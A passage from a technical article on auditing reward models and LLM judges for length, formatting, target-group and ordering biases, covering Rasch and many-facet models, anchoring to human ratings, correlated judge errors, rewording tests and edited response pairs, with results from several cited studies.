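The auditor can also estimate the scorer's severity separately in each condition and compare the estimates. Suppose human raters give a set of long responses and a set of short ones the same quality, 0, and an LLM judge checks both sets against criteria of difficulty 0. The long responses pass 60 of 100 checks and the short ones pass 50 of 100. The judge's severity is then −log(60/40) = −0.41 for long responses and 0 for short ones. Relative to the average of the two, β is −0.20 for long responses and 0.20 for short ones. The difference of 0.41 has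 a standard error of 0.29, so it could easily be due to chance. With four times as many checks and the same pass rates, the standard error would be 0.14 and the difference would be significant.

Eckes describes the usual procedure in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners. The software first estimates quality, difficulty and severity without the β terms. It then fixes those values, estimates each β from the remaining deviations and divides each estimate by its standard error. Testing 12 judges on five cues takes 60 tests, and about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. For this reason, Eckes advises a stricter cutoff when there are many comparisons.

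Unlike a constant severity, β can survive when a reward model compares two responses. If A is long and B is short, the score gap is:

r_A − r_B = θ_A − θ_B − (β_long − β_short)

With the values above, a long response scores 0.41 higher than an equally good short one, which gives it a 60% chance of winning. The term cancels if both responses are long or if the cue is in their shared prompt. An audit of a model used only for ranking should therefore focus on cues that can differ between two responses to the same prompt.

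### Nine language models rating hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol used both versions of this test on nine LLMs that rated social media comments. People wrote the comments, so the results describe how LLMs rate human text and are not evidence about reward models.

The comments came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about each comment they rated. The questions range from whether the comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from the human answers, a step called anchoring. They then estimated only the models' severities and the rating thresholds. A severe rater here is one who is less likely than others to call a comment hateful, and all nine models were less severe than the median human.

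To test the effect of question order, Sachdeva and Boudol had the models rate 70 comments twice, the second time with the questions reversed so that the question about genocide came first. Most models became more severe, but the change was significant for only four: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. These four also scored lowest on a general capability index. Their odds ratios for the change ranged from 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 to 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. An odds ratio of 1.84 is a shift of 0.61 logits, which cuts the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers by almost half.

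The other test asked whether severity depended on the group a comment targeted. It used 5,990 comments and 14 groups, which gave 126 combinations of model and group. Of these, 82 differed significantly from the model's usual severity. Even at the 10% level, the loosest that the paper marks, chance alone would produce only about 13. The clearest patterns were:

| Group targeted | How readily the models flagged hatefulness, compared with expectation |
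|---|---|
| Muslims | More readily in all nine models |
| Jewish people | More readily in most models |
| Gay people | Less readily in most models |
| Black people | Generally less readily in the more capable models, more readily in the less capable ones |

Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 were the most sensitive to the target group.

The evidence that question order affects severity is stronger than the evidence that the target group does. Each model rated the same comments in both orders, so an error in a comment's human score would affect both severities about equally. Comments about Muslims and comments about gay people are different texts, so comparing them relies on the human scores being right for both. They may not be, since Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier work in which human raters labeled comments differently when the target was a group they identified with.

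If the human raters underestimated how hateful anti-Muslim comments were, nine fair models would all appear too quick to flag them. That can't explain the split over comments about Black people, because an error in the human scores would make all nine models appear biased in the same direction. At least some of the models must treat those comments differently from one another.

### When every scorer shares the bonus

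Suppose three reward models add 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 logits to a response's score for every extra 100 words, and otherwise measure quality perfectly. A response with a true quality of 1 logit and 200 extra words scores 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8.

An auditor with no outside measure of quality has to estimate it from these scores. The average is 2.0, so the response appears to have a quality of 2. The three models then appear to deviate by 0.2, 0 and −0.2, or 0.1, 0 and −0.1 per unit of length. In general, with c_j for model j's bonus and L for length:

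score = θ + c_j L = (θ + 0.5L) + (c_j − 0.5)L

The first bracket is the same for all three models, so the analysis treats it as quality. Because this bracket includes the average bonus of 0.5, the audit finds one model slightly biased toward length, one unbiased and one slightly biased against length.

Human ratings can serve as an anchor, but they may have a length bonus of their own. If it is 0.2, people rate the same response 1.4, and the three models appear to have bonuses of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If people overvalue length more than the models do, all three models appear to penalize it:

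| Reference for quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average of the three models | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Human ratings with a bonus of 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Human ratings with a bonus of 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Every estimate is relative to the reference, but the differences between the models are the same in every row. An auditor can therefore be confident that model 1 favors length by 0.2 logits more than model 3 does, without knowing whether either is fair.

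The standard two-step procedure fails to detect a shared bonus for the same reason. Linacre (2012) explains in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, a tutorial for the program Facets, that the program calculates β from the differences between actual and expected marks. By then, the quality estimates already include the shared bonus, so it doesn't show up in those differences.

Sachdeva and Boudol's data contain a real case, although there the shared tendency affected the estimated difficulty of the questions. On the human scale, the models were generally less likely than expected to call a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. For example, 65% of people but only 22% of the models called a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language dehumanizing. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a model to the LLM ratings alone, much of this tendency appeared as greater difficulty for these three questions.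 The human and LLM scales still ranked the comments similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. An auditor who had only the LLM ratings would have had no reason to suspect that the models applied "dehumanizing" differently from people.

### Deciding what the shared part means

Examiners have the same problem when a whole panel of raters might favor one group. In the Council of Europe guide, Eckes tests for gender bias in a German writing exam whose essays carried the candidates' full names. Women's average proficiency was 0.66 logits above men's. This gap could reflect better writing, a preference shared by all the raters, or both. Eckes, citing Myford and Wolfe, says one can interpret such a gap only with prior knowledge of how the groups should differ. A review of 165 studies had found that women did slightly better on verbal tasks, so Eckes concluded there was no sign of bias across the panel.

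That evidence is fairly weak, because a gap in the expected direction could still be partly due to bias. Eckes also tested each rater separately and found no significant difference in severity toward women and men. This shows that the raters were consistent with one another in how they treated gender, but they would also be consistent if they all gave women the same bonus.

When a study compares only a few conditions, one difference can look like several separate biases. *Writing Task Performance and First Language Background on an ESL Placement Exam* (Eskin, 2023) compared Spanish and Japanese speakers on two English writing tasks. A customer review appeared biased against the Japanese speakers, and an argumentative essay appeared biased in their favor. Because the model estimates each candidate's ability from both tasks together, a group that does worse than expected on one has to do better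 than expected on the other. The data show that the gap between the groups differed between the tasks, but they can't show which task was fair.

Common sense can sometimes show whether an unexpected score comes from the judge or the performance. In Linacre's tutorial, a judge called Brahe gives a junior scientist called David 25 points for creativity when the model predicts about 17. Either Brahe was unusually lenient or David was unusually creative in front of Brahe, and Linacre says only the first explanation makes sense. Common sense can't settle whether a higher score for a longer answer reflects bias, because longer answers often are better.

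### More comparisons do not help

With only one scorer, even the differences in the table above are unavailable. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for a common way of correcting LLM judges, which adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates it together with each response's quality:

log odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + c(L_A − L_B)

If we raise every response's quality by d times its length and lower c by d, the two changes cancel for any number d, and every comparison has the same probability as before. A judge with a length bonus of 0.6 will therefore produce the same data as an unbiased judge when each unit of length adds 0.6 to quality. The earlier regression for pairs avoids this problem by taking quality from human ratings instead of estimating it from the judge's choices.

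Xu and colleagues confirmed the result on 48 sets of real verdicts. They fixed c at different values, re-estimated the qualities each time and measured how well the model fitted. The fit never changed, even with 26 times as many comparisons. They say that the mathematics would not surprise a psychometrician, but that people who correct LLM judges often report c as if they had measured it.

Software will still return an estimate of c if the auditor supplies a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are likely. When the apparent quality of responses rises with length, the usual priors attribute most of that rise to bias. This is right only if longer responses are no better than shorter ones. Xu and colleagues built a test where that was true by adding empty elaboration to answers at random. With the correction, five inexpensive judges identified 20 to 32 percentage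 points more of the five best answers. On a set of news summaries where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the same correction reduced the share identified from 52% to 43%.

One remedy is to apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality. But where the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 34% of the time with ten comparisons and 59% of the time with 40. The other remedy is to write the same content in a short and a long version and assume that both are equally good. Comparisons between the two versions then measure c directly.

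*CARE* (2026), however, models the scores of several LLM judges as a mixture of true quality and influences that the judges share, and proves that the two can be separated without trusted labels under certain conditions. One version treats a dominant pattern in the scores as quality. The conditions for separation take the place of an anchor. In the example of the three reward models, "true quality plus a large shared bonus" and "apparent quality plus small differences" fit the scores equally well, so any method that chooses between them must assume something about what quality looks like.

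### Human preferences as the reference

The choice of reference can reverse a familiar finding. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) modeled an LLM judge's score as human preference plus an effect for each of many cues, such as length and formatting. They tested six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on rated responses from BigGen Bench and comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

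All six judges scored longer responses lower than people did. An increase of one standard deviation in length lowered a judge's score, relative to human preference, by 0.39 to 0.83 logits on BigGen Bench and by 0.54 to 2.05 on Chatbot Arena. The judges also gave more credit than people did for bold text on Chatbot Arena, and less for creative and engaging answers. A judge that gives longer answers higher scores will still have a negative length coefficient if people favor those answers even more, so these figures don't show that the judges penalized length.

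Researchers more often report that LLM judges overvalue length, but Spiliopoulou and colleagues found almost no difference between LLM judges and their three trained raters. Maia Polo and colleagues say their findings disagree with the AlpacaEval work because it focused on whole models, while they analyzed individual responses. The choice of human raters for comparison probably matters too, since visitors to Chatbot Arena may value length more than trained raters do.

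Random error may explain part of the effect. The method predicts human ratings from the judge's score and the cues, so in effect it compares responses with the same judge score. Errors in that score create a false gap, as errors in human ratings do, but in the opposite direction. If people generally prefer longer answers, the judge will appear to penalize length even if it has no bias.

Maia Polo and colleagues argue that anyone who wants a judge to agree with people should correct it relative to human preferences, because removing all influence of a feature that people also value would make agreement worse. This makes sense for predicting human ratings, but it doesn't help an auditor who suspects that people overvalue length.

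### A Bayesian regression for scorers and cues

An auditor with several scorers, several cues and uneven amounts of data may need a more flexible model than standard Rasch software offers. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute describe one in *Skewed Score*. (Magda Dubois is not the Dubois who led the work on length-controlled AlpacaEval.) The framework uses Bayesian regressions to predict ratings or pairwise choices from who graded the response, which language model wrote it and what cues it has. Software for it is freely available.

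For pairwise choices, their model for length is:

log odds of choosing the first answer = constant + effect of the pair of language models + effect of the grader + b_j × difference in length

The slope b_j is grader j's preference for length. The model assumes that all the graders' slopes come from one normal distribution, and it estimates the distribution's mean and spread together with the slopes. This pulls each estimate toward the group average, and uncertain estimates move the most. Suppose the slopes average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one grader's own data give an estimate of 0.9. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the model reduces it to 0.58, but if the standard error is 0.05, the model reduces it only to 0.82. An auditor can therefore include graders with few ratings, although the model will understate the bias of a grader that really is unusual.

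Other versions add a term for each combination of grader and language model, to test whether graders favor their own output. A term can also be added for each combination of grader and question. All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data about a fictional researcher who compares her own grades with those of automated graders, so they show how to set up and read the models but not how biased real graders are.

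Like the AlpacaEval regression, the length model has no quality rating for each answer, so b_j can partly reflect real quality. In the simulated example, the automated grader has a positive slope, and Dubois and colleagues infer that it prefers longer answers irrespective of their quality. In a real audit, the slope alone would not justify that conclusion. The difference between the automated grader's slope and the researcher's is more informative if both respond equally to quality, but it is again relative to a human reference.

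Estimating a separate quality term for each answer from the same choices would bring back the problem that Xu and colleagues identified. The auditor could then estimate how the graders' slopes differ, but the average slope would come from the prior. An auditor can check for this by moving the center of the prior from 0 to 0.5 and refitting the model. If the estimated average moves by the same amount, the data contain no information about it. Adding an outside quality rating for each answer solves the problem, as long as the auditor reports the result relative to those ratings.

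Dubois and colleagues suggest that auditors decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, and mention −0.18 to 0.18 logits as a common range. Without an anchor, the three reward models in the earlier example have estimated length effects of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, all within this range. The auditor would therefore call them practically unbiased, although even the least biased adds 0.4 logits for every extra unit of length.

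## Checking the assumptions for a learned scorer

DIF tests and Rasch models assume that a scorer's errors are partly random, that different scorers make different errors, that quality is a single quantity, and that marks have a meaningful unit. A reward model can violate all four assumptions, and the software will usually still return results that look normal.

### Scores with no random error

A Rasch model gives the probability of each mark, as if the same scorer might mark the same response differently on another occasion. A scalar reward model gives the same response the same score every time. The formulas still work if the probability describes a group of responses, so that a 60% chance of acceptance at some level of quality means the reward model accepts 60% of the responses at that level. Which ones it accepts depends on wording, topic and other features that the quality rating doesn't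 capture.

Scoring each response several times, as an exam board might do with human markers, makes the results look more precise than they are. Suppose an audit of 200 responses finds a length bonus of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.12, which is not significant. If the auditor scores every response five times and enters all 1,000 scores, ordinary regression software will report a standard error of about 0.12/√5 = 0.05. The bonus now looks highly significant, although the repeat scores add no information. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a reliability coefficient from such data is also exactly 1.

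Rescoring a few responses shows whether a scorer is deterministic. Many LLM judges are, because auditors often run them at temperature 0. At that setting the model always picks the most likely next word, so changing the random seed has no effect. At higher temperatures the scores vary, but this variation comes only from random word choice under one fixed set of instructions.

For the exact texts in the audit set, a deterministic scorer's average bonus is a known figure. The uncertainty is about other prompts and other wordings. To estimate the part that comes from prompts, an auditor can use a bootstrap:

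1. Draw prompts at random from the audit set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Keep all the responses to each drawn prompt together, and recalculate the bonus.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

The auditor has to resample independent units. An audit set with 20 variations on each of 50 prompts has 50 independent units, not 1,000. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* resamples pairs of texts for most of its statistics, but whole occupations when a statistic averages over occupations.

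### Rewording the same content

Small changes in wording can change which response a reward model scores higher. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading models after applying 28 kinds of change to the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. The changes included paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation, and most should not have affected which response was better. Changing only the format of the final answer in math problems could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%. In the original math pairs, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading, so the models may have learned to rely on the formatting.

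In a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on ordinary chat and 12 on safety. These figures understate how many verdicts changed, because verdicts that switched from wrong to right offset some that switched from right to wrong. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning enough to justify a different verdict.

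Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, uses this kind of variation to measure reliability. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes its two steps. A generalizability study splits the variance in scores by source, such as raters and tasks. A decision study then uses those results to work out how many raters or tasks an assessment needs.

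For a reward model, the sources of variance could be responses and rewordings. Suppose the variance between responses is 1.0 and the variance between rewordings of the same response is 0.25. With one wording, differences between responses account for 1/1.25 = 80% of the variance in scores. Averaging over four wordings raises this to 1/(1 + 0.25/4) = 94%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* simulates this design for a judge that is deterministic under any one set of instructions. Repeated scoring would have given a reliability of 1, but the design with three versions of the instructions gave an average estimate of 0.865, and any single estimate from three versions is imprecise.

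A scalar reward model has no grading instructions, so the auditor has to reword the user's prompt or the response. The rewording must not change the cue. If the cue is length and the paraphrases vary in length, the estimate of noise will include part of the length effect.

### Judges under small changes to the prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, built a fuller test for LLM judges. They ran seven judges at temperature 0 on summaries, dialogue, assistant responses and generated images. Each judge worked from four versions of the grading prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for a few words. They then fitted a graded response model, which treats the four versions as four test items:

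P(mark of at least k) = σ(α_p(θ − β_pk))

θ is the quality of the sample, which is the same for all four versions. Version p has its own thresholds β_pk and its own discrimination α_p, which measures how sharply marks rise with quality.

Two statistics summarize the result. For each version, Choi and colleagues measure how much the estimated quality varies among samples with the same mark. C_V is the standard deviation of this figure across the four versions divided by its mean, and they accept values up to 0.10. The other statistic, ρ, is the share of the variance in estimated quality that reflects differences between samples and not estimation error. It should be at least 0.7. Some of the results were:

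| Judge | Task | C_V | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Relevance of summaries | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Coherence of summaries | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | Fluency of summaries | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Factual consistency of summaries | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Perceptual quality of generated images | 1.11 | 0.94 |

No judge met both standards on every criterion. More detailed instructions often improved C_V. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a dialogue sounded, C_V fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and then to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

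Neither statistic is enough for a bias audit. C_V would not change if a typing error made a judge lower every mark by one point, because the same samples would still share a mark. An auditor should also compare average marks between versions. A high ρ is weak evidence too, because the four versions are nearly identical prompts to the same judge. A judge that gave each sample the same wrong mark all four times would have a high ρ. Choi and colleagues suggest DIF analysis to test for self-preference, position and verbosity biases, but leave those tests to future work.

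### Scorers that make the same errors

Rasch models assume that scorers' errors are independent at a given level of quality. When scorers share errors, as the three reward models did in the earlier length example, a Rasch model treats the shared error as quality and produces standard errors that are too small.

A simple formula shows how much information a panel loses. If n scorers have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent scorers, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of scorers:

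m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten scorers with a correlation of r = 0.4 are equivalent to m = 10/4.6 = 2.2 independent ones. Adding more scorers doesn't help much, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 here.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to panels of LLM judges:

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
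|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain: open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain: six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The ten open-weight judges are five models, each used with two styles of prompt. Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, for 1,000 items that 100 people had also labeled. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The first five supplied 90% of the panel's effective votes, and the full panel was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member.

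Ignoring the dependence can change the result of a significance test. Hossain and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses in samples of 100 pairs, using all ten open-weight judges. One test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, and the other counted each pair once. In 28% of samples from one category of prompts, the difference was significant only in the first test. In math, this happened in at most 2% of samples. The preferred responses were better according to the benchmark's labels, so the first test gave the right result but overstated the strength of the evidence. If two systems were equally good, the same error would produce false findings.

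The figure for the three frontier judges may exaggerate their dependence. They were right about 92% of the time, so mistakes in the benchmark's labels could make up a large share of their apparent errors. For example, if three judges each err independently on 5% of pairs and 3% of the labels are wrong, all three will usually answer the mislabeled pairs correctly and be marked wrong together. Their measured accuracy will be about 92% and their error correlation about 0.33, even though their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation for the ten open-weight judges, but those judges were right only 63% of the time, so label errors would matter much less for them.

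These figures come from LLM judges, but reward models can share errors for similar reasons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built from Llama or Gemma language models. The reward models scored single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and friendship. The same difference appeared when the researchers trained reward models from both families on identical data. One-word answers are far from normal use, but the experiment shows that preference training does not erase what a reward model inherits from its base model.

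A panel of eight Llama-based and two Gemma-based models could make the Gemma models look biased just because they are outnumbered. Shared training data is harder to spot than a shared base model. Of the five reward models that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* examines most closely, three use Llama 3 or 3.1, and one was trained on data derived from another's training data.

Estimating r requires trusted labels, because good scorers agree with each other even when their errors are unrelated. With human ratings, the auditor can put the ratings and both scorers' outputs on the same scale, subtract the rating from each output, and correlate the differences. Error in the ratings inflates r, as wrong labels do. If each response has two independent ratings, the auditor can measure one scorer's errors against the first rating and the other scorer's against the second. Rating error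 then no longer creates a correlation, though it still weakens a real one.

The correlation may also change with the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that agree on ordinary responses often disagree about responses from a language model that has been trained against a reward model. Whatever the value of r, an auditor can avoid false precision by averaging the panel's scores for each response and then resampling prompts, as with a single scorer. Choosing scorers with different base models and training data may lower r, but the auditor still has to measure it. In Hossain and colleagues' data, frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

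### More than one kind of quality

Matching on a single quality rating assumes that two responses with the same rating deserve the same score. But a reward model may weigh correctness, safety and tone differently from one prompt to the next. For example, ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt.

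Changing weights can look like a length bias in a model that ignores length. Suppose human raters give correctness and tone equal weight in their overall rating. The reward model gives correctness a weight of 0.8 on medical questions and 0.2 in casual chat, and gives the rest to tone. The long response below is more correct, and the short one is friendlier:

| | Correctness | Tone | Human overall rating | Reward, medical | Reward, chat |
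|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long response | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Short response | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

An audit that matches on the overall rating will find a length bonus of 1.2 points on medical questions and a length penalty of 1.2 points in chat. If the audit set has equal numbers of medical and chat examples, the bonus and penalty will cancel and the model will look unbiased. The direction of the error depends entirely on which qualities tend to accompany length.

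The auditor can detect the problem by replacing the overall rating in the regression with separate ratings for correctness and tone, and by fitting a separate regression for each type of prompt. In this example, the length effect then falls to zero. The model may still give tone too much weight in chat, but that needs a different correction than a bias toward length would.

If an LLM judge marks several criteria, a second dimension can show up in the marks. Under the Rasch model, the residuals left after subtracting the predicted marks should be unrelated between criteria. Yen's Q3 statistic is the correlation between the residuals for two criteria. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) describes a common rule of examining any pair with a Q3 above 0.2, though thresholds vary widely. With few responses, that rule raises many false alarms. For 48 responses, chance alone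 gives Q3 a standard deviation of about 0.14, so roughly one pair in six would fall outside ±0.2. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, which has 48 responses per prompt, simulates data with independent criteria and flags only pairs whose Q3 is larger than 95% of the simulated values.

A high Q3 can also come from halo or from two criteria that overlap in meaning, so the auditor needs to read the criteria as well.

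### Where people and LLMs find judging hard

In the summarization study described earlier, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, the human and LLM panels agreed moderately about quality, but their marks deviated from the Rasch predictions in different places. The researchers call the size of these deviations "residual hardness". For each summary and dimension, it is the average distance between the actual marks y and the predicted marks ŷ over the panel's R raters:

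H = Σ|y − ŷ| / R

The table shows how often this value was above the panel's own median:

| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

The two panels' hardness values were still only weakly correlated when the researchers gave each rater a separate severity for each dimension and when they excluded raters who fitted the model poorly. The researchers suggest that checking a summary's facts against its source is particularly hard for LLMs.

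The correlation is probably weak partly because the human values are noisy, since each averages only eight deviations. Comparing two halves of the human panel would show how high a correlation to expect. The differences between dimensions are more convincing because each percentage summarizes 1,600 cases. But the largest LLM had only 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to stronger judges.

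A high hardness value shows where a single quality estimate leaves the most unexplained, but hardness has no direction, so it doesn't show bias for or against anything. Simple features of the text, including summary length, helped predict which cases were hard for LLMs but easy for people, though not accurately. The natural next step for a bias audit is to keep the sign of each deviation and test whether the signed deviation rises or falls with length.

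### Arbitrary units

The logit has the same definition in every Rasch analysis, but each reward model has its own unit. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* gives an extreme example from sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Across 60 occupations, the average absolute gap between scores for the female and male versions was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM. The first gap is more than 10,000 times the second, but this is almost no evidence of which model is more biased. If two answers to the same prompt typically scored 500 points apart on Eurus and 0.01 apart on ArmoRM, the gender gap would be about a twentieth of the typical difference for Eurus and a fifth for ArmoRM.

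The paper therefore compares models by how often each version wins. This measure doesn't depend on the unit, but it ignores the size of the gaps. Suppose a reward model scores the longer of two equally good answers higher in 95 of 100 pairs, but only by 0.001, when other answers usually differ by 2 points. The log odds, log(95/5) = 2.9, suggest an enormous bias, but that bias would almost never decide which of several real candidates wins. An auditor should report both the win rate and the size of the gap, measured in units of quality or of the typical difference between answers to the same prompt.

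Rescaling can also make a constant bonus appear to depend on quality. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 points at every level of quality, and a developer converts the scores to a range from 0 to 1 with the function σ. The bonus then raises a response that scored 0 from 0.50 to 0.62, but raises one that scored 3 only from 0.95 to 0.97. The same bias is uniform DIF on the original scale but non-uniform DIF after the conversion. An effect that changes sign with quality is safer evidence of non-uniform DIF, because no transformation that keeps the scores in order can turn a bonus into a penalty.

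### Cutting scores into categories

When an auditor cuts continuous rewards into marks for a many-facet Rasch model, the choice of cutoffs affects how much bias the audit finds. Suppose the cutoffs are whole numbers and long responses get a bonus of 0.3. The bonus doesn't change the marks of long responses that would otherwise score 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, but it raises those that would score 1.8 and 1.9 by a full mark. If the first group is about cooking and the second about law, the audit will find a length bias in law only.

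The choice of cutoffs can also determine how severe a model looks. If the auditor cuts each model's scores at that model's own quintiles, every model gives each mark from 1 to 5 to a fifth of the responses, so all the models average 3 and look equally severe. If the auditor instead uses the same numerical cutoffs for every model, the models' arbitrary zero points determine which ones look harsh, and a model with closely spaced scores appears to avoid high and low marks.

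The usual fit statistics do not reliably detect that last problem. In *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, Jin and Eckes simulated raters who favored the middle of the scale to different degrees. Infit was inconsistent as an indicator and could mislead when criteria differed widely in difficulty. A rater who gives average marks on easy and hard criteria alike departs from the model's predictions, which can push infit above 1 rather than below it. A better indicator was the correlation between a rater's expected marks and residuals, which is negative when the rater marks good work too low and weak work too high.

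LLM judges already give marks in categories, but they may not use all of them. Choi and colleagues point out that a judge that gives only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale has two thresholds to estimate, while one that uses every mark has four, so their thresholds are not comparable. The choice of scale also affects reliability. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for dialogue with a five-point one, ρ for naturalness rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

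Linear regression on a scalar reward model's raw scores needs no cutoffs. An auditor who needs categories, for example to put reward models and human raters in the same Rasch analysis, should repeat the analysis with three, five and seven categories and with the cutoffs moved by half a category. If the estimated length bonus changes substantially or reverses, it depends on the cutoffs and is not a reliable measure of the reward model's bias.

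## Testing length and style with edited responses

The tests so far compare different responses that are supposed to be equally good, so they depend on how well someone has measured quality. An auditor can avoid much of this dependence by changing one cue in a response and scoring both versions. The versions are an edited pair if they differ, as far as possible, only in that cue. The method also works for demographic cues such as names, but its difficulties are clearest with length and style.

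### What an edited pair measures

If Y(1) is a response with the cue and Y(0) is the same response without it, the effect of the cue on a scorer r is:

effect = average of [r(Y(1)) − r(Y(0))]

Taking the difference between the reward model's scores for the original and edited responses cancels the effect of whatever they share, such as the topic and the facts. If the edit leaves quality unchanged, nobody has to rate either version.

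Matching instead measures how much higher a scorer rates naturally long responses than short ones with the same quality rating. Long responses may also have more headings or a friendlier tone, so the estimate includes the effects of those features too. Matching is closer to how scorers are used in best-of-n selection, which chooses among natural responses, but edited pairs are better for identifying which feature is responsible for a difference in scores.

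Edits can also change quality by accident. In the notation of the earlier regression, the score gap within a pair is:

r(edited) − r(original) = β × change in quality + γ × change in length + effect of other changes

In the earlier example, one point of quality raised the score by 1.2 and 100 extra words raised it by 0.3, so adding 200 words should raise the score by 0.6. But if the padding also makes the answer 0.3 points worse, the score rises by only 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24. An auditor who assumes that quality stayed the same will estimate the length effect at 0.12 per 100 words, less than half its true size.

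Adding a cue and removing it can also give different results. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to suggest which features explain a reward model's preference for one response over another. They tested each feature by adding it to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one. For FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, 65% of the features suggested by the best explainer raised the score when added, but only 48% also lowered it when removed. A feature with no effect would pass both tests about a quarter of the time by chance, so an auditor should average the score changes over many pairs and in both directions.

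### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting is the easiest cue to edit, because deleting the markers for bold text leaves every word in place. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected language models' responses to Chatbot Arena prompts and removed one formatting feature at a time, making 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows how often the version with the feature won, with ties counted as half a win:

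| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% |

With 200 pairs, chance alone can move a win rate about 7 points from 50%, so ArmoRM shows no clear preference for or against lists or emojis. FsfairX strongly favors bold text but disfavors emojis, so a single "formatting bias" score would mean little. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX fine-tuned to reduce several biases, has a weaker preference for bold text than the original but a stronger preference for lists.

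Like all win rates, these don't measure the size of the score gaps. They also don't show whether a preference is justified. For example, a link can contain information that the reader needs.

Auditors can only edit the cues they think of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had a language model propose and refine candidate biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often favors responses with made-up content and responses with redundant spacing, a cue few auditors would have thought to test.

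### Rewriting twice

Changing the length of a response takes more than deleting a few symbols. Auditors usually ask a language model to rewrite it, and the model tends to fix grammar or change the tone as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by comparing two rewrites with each other, not with the original. For a short response, the steps are:

1. Ask a language model to make the response longer and change nothing else.
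2. Ask it to make the longer version short again and change nothing else.
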